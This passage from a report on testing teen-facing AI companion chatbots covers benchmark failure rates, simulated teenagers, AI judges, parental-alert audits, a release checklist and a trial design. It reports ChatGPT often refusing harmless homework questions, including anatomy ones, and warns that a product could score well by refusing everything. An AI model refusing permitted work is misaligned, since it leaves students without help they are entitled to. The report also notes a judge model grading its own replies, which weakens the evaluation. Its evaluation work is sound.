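The prompt reduced failures for every chatbot, but failure rates with it still ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest effort setting to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

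A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, so these rates don't mean that a quarter of conversations go wrong. But some of the improvement is only partial. With the prompt, the share of partly adequate replies on emotional dependence rose from 42% to 67%, and only about 18% fully met the criterion.

The prompt worked best on behavior it explicitly discouraged. It didn't improve the chatbot's responses to indirect suicide risk, where the chatbot has to notice a danger the teenager hasn't named. A company therefore can't rely on a paragraph of instructions to protect Hannah when she only hints at suicide. The prompt also helps only if the company knows the user's age, and age prediction can mistake a teenager for an adult.

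Without the prompt, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice when the teenager pushed back. With the prompt, failures rose by only 4.0 points on substance misuse, but still by 9.9 on diagnosis and 7.7 on medication advice. This is a serious weakness in a companion for people in treatment, who have many reasons to ask again about a diagnosis or a dose.

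Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt but by only 1.6 points with it, so a simple instruction seems to work in this case.

Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots recorded before replying. When the reasoning did not identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not include every required step, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it included them all. Part of this gap may exist because the risks that chatbots identify are easier to handle. Chatbots that deliberately skipped a step almost always did so because the teenager had refused help. Developers should therefore specify when a chatbot should stop suggesting help after a refusal and when, as in a suicidal crisis, it should continue.

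### Simulated teenagers and AI judges

Four clinicians compared two candidate models for the role of the teenager. They rated the model the researchers chose "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No adolescents checked its messages. Simulation also can't show whether a real teenager would lose trust in a product over six months, or close the app on hearing a parent nearby.

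The judge's accuracy is hard to assess. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 ratings, but most of those ratings were that a criterion didn't apply. Both the judge and the clinicians' majority scored a reply in only 58 cases, where their agreement was 0.66 (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Those cases average fewer than three per criterion, too few to show how reliable the judge is on abuse, for example. The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often (their agreement was 0.55 across all ratings), so human judgment isn't a perfect standard.

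The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was also one of the 18 chatbots, so it graded its own replies. A company that adopts this method should use judges from at least two developers and have clinicians read every serious failure and a sample of the passes. It should also pay teenagers and young adults to say where the simulated user sounds wrong.

### Other benchmarks and tests of whole products

KORA Bench also scores whole conversations and covers ages 7 to 17, including younger children whom SAFE-Teen leaves out. According to Mock and colleagues' comparison, clinicians did not write its scenarios, and it doesn't test different replies at the same point in a conversation. DistressBench has clinician-written scenarios but doesn't score full conversations. SAFE-Teen has every feature in the comparison, but Mock and colleagues chose those features.

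A youth benchmark from apgard, built on KORA's tool, tests how AI responds to requests for help with concealment. In one scenario, a teenager asks how to hide self-harm marks before gym, and in another, a teenager wants to make restrictive eating look normal in a food journal. Such requests matter in any product that involves carers, because the teenager is asking the companion to help hide a problem from them. The scenarios are automatically generated, though, and apgard planned a separate test, for the end of 2026, of warning signs that build up over time.

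These benchmarks test models on their own, so they can't show whether a product alerts a linked parent. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT's alerts by using a child's account and monitoring the linked parent's inbox. The parent received alerts most often for physical harm, sometimes for pornography or health questions, and never for privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware. The system may still be working as intended, because OpenAI promises alerts only in limited situations.

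ChatGPT also often refused harmless homework questions, including some about anatomy. Testers should count such refusals alongside dangerous replies, or a product could score well by refusing everything. Ersoz and colleagues suggest sending parents summaries of the harmless questions that ChatGPT blocked. Fixing the refusals would be better, because the summaries would tell parents what their child is curious about when nobody is in danger.

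A product can also get worse after an update. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. On those prompts:

- The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%.
- The share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.
- The share containing any question fell from nearly all to 13%.

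Replies to the mental health prompts became shorter but harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade to nearly a tenth-grade reading level. The app interrupted one conversation about psychosis with a prompt to choose which of two replies the tester preferred. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating. Testing the model alone would not have caught these interruptions. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new teen mode may not have caused the worse results. But a company has to catch a decline whatever its cause, so it should rerun its tests after every significant update.

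### A release checklist

| Part of the design | What to measure | Sign of failure | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Failures on each risk when users hide facts, decline help or argue | The companion gives in to pressure, or misses danger the user only hints at | Outside clinicians, with teenagers reviewing the simulated user |
| Links | Whether parents and teenagers can explain what a link changes and how to end it | A teenager thinks a parent will never get an alert, or a parent expects transcripts | Usability researchers who interview parent and child separately |
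| Visibility | What parents guess about a child from sample topic lists or records of use | Parents guess a secret about sexuality or abuse, or wrongly suspect drugs | Privacy researchers and a youth panel that includes LGBTQ teenagers |
| Alerts | How many staged dangers reach a safe adult, how fast, and how many harmless chats cause an alert | An alert is late, has no time on it, or goes to a parent described as violent | Outside testers and child-protection specialists |
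| Referral | What the companion does after each refusal | It repeats the same number, or never mentions human help again | Crisis counselors and people who have been through a crisis |
| Clinician sharing | Errors and omissions in summaries, checked against the original chats | The summary contains an invented fact or a line the user didn't approve | Clinicians, patients and a privacy officer |

Testers should also try to get around the controls. The institute found that teenagers could escape Quiet Hours, the period when a parent has made ChatGPT unavailable, by changing the time zone on their device. Testers should also check promises made to users. OpenAI tells adults who have named a trusted contact that if they don't see a warning in ChatGPT, no reviewer will read the conversation and the contact will not hear about it. A tester can check from outside whether the contact hears anything,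 but only an auditor with access to OpenAI's records can check whether a reviewer read the conversation.

The company should set its pass marks before testing, based on how severe each harm is. The institute uses a 95% threshold for the most severe harms, and ChatGPT for Teens fell below it on three of the five. For alerts to violent parents, even 95% is too low, since one mistake in 20 could put several teenagers in the hospital.

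Small tests can't establish that a failure is rare. If a companion passes *n* similar tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 100 passes, the rate could still be about 3%, and the company would need about 300 passes to show that it is below 1%. For Joel's case, those 300 tests would need to be varied conversations with a frightened teenager rather than repeats of the same one.

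### What to measure once people use it

Companies publish little about what happens after release. In its first report on teenagers' use, issued in October 2026, OpenAI put the average at under 15 minutes a day. Fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, Geo News reported. But with tens of millions of teenage users, even 1% is hundreds of thousands of people. After a reminder to take a break, nearly half paused or stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway.

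Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published outcomes for alerts to parents or trusted contacts, such as how many alerts were right or what the recipients did. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert to a trusted contact may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing, but it doesn't say how often this happens. A company needs to track at least six outcomes.

**Missed cases** are the hardest to find. In the earlier example of a million linked accounts, the detector misses 150 teenagers at risk in a week, or about one in 6,600 of the accounts it doesn't flag. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of these accounts at random would probably find one or two. They would do better to check conversations that scored just below the threshold, and to investigate when a family or hospital reports a crisis that produced no alert. Both methods involve reading private messages that the detector didn't flag,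 so the privacy notice must disclose this and reviewers shouldn't see names.

To identify **false alerts**, the company should ask the user and the caregiver separately whether the alert was correct, the next day and again a month later. A frightened teenager may tell her mother she was joking, and her mother may then report a correct alert as false.

**Unlinking** is easy to count. The useful figure is how many teenagers unlink their accounts in the month after a parent receives an alert, compared with similar teenagers whose parents received none.

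The company can easily misread why a teenager confides less in the companion after an alert. Hannah may write less about her mood because she is talking to her mother instead, or because she has opened a second account. The company should ask a sample of teenagers whom they would tell if things got worse, because an answer of "nobody" is a worse sign than lower use of the app.

**Referrals acted on** counts referrals where the user reached a person, since a click on a hotline link doesn't show that anyone answered. Where the law lets the companion use the earlier conversation, it can ask the user a few days later whether they reached someone. Crisis services could also report the total number of people who came through the app. Many users won't answer the follow-up, as happened in the Koko trial, so the company should also report how many didn't reply.

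**Harm at home** includes punishment, violence, being forced to come out or having a phone taken away. Only the teenager can report most of these harms, and a survey on a phone that Joel's father can open would be dangerous. A trained person should first explain what they would have to report to others, then ask through a channel the teenager has chosen.

### A staged trial

These measures can show that something is going wrong, but not whether alerts help. Teenagers whose parents receive alerts are in more trouble to begin with, so they will probably do worse than other teenagers even if every alert does some good. A fair comparison needs similar teenagers whose parents didn't receive alerts.

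The company could start with an eight-week pilot of about 200 linked families, interviewing parents and teenagers separately. The pilot would be too small to show whether alerts work, but it can reveal problems such as a confusing message or a reviewer who takes six hours to respond. The company should fix these before starting a randomized trial.

Withholding all help from a suicidal teenager for the sake of a comparison would be indefensible, so a trial could connect every teenager directly to a crisis service and also send alerts to a random half of the families. A company can comply with Adam's Law by making that direct connection. If a teenager in either group had already taken something harmful or stopped replying, the company would call for emergency help.

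The main outcome could be whether the teenager talked to an adult about the danger within a week. Suppose 50% do so with the crisis connection alone, and the company wants to detect a rise to 60%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 teenagers.

If only half of the teenagers answer the follow-up, the trial needs about 1,540 teenagers in danger. At the rates in the earlier example, 100,000 linked families would produce about 120 correct alerts a week if all of them received alerts. Recruitment would then take around 13 weeks, or longer if the same teenagers came up repeatedly. The trial could also count unlinking and harm at home, but it would be far too small to measure deaths.

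The parent and the teenager should each consent, in separate conversations, to a trial in which the parent may not receive an alert. Many parents will refuse, and a teenager should be able to refuse without the parent learning who said no. The analysis should keep every family in its original group, even if the teenager unlinks their account, because driving teenagers away is one of the harms the trial is meant to detect. An independent board should see the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial, for example if alerts lead to violence. The company should commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

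A similar trial for adults could test the two-day delay on removing a trusted contact by offering it to half of new users. The delay might keep Paula as a contact during a manic week, but it might also discourage people from naming one.

Recruiting through parents would leave out most teenagers like Joel, so a good average result among families who volunteered would not justify sending alerts to his father. American rules for federally regulated research let an ethics board waive a parent's permission where requiring it would be unreasonable, for example with abused children. Researchers could recruit some of these teenagers through youth shelters or school clinics and ask which adult they would have wanted the company to call.
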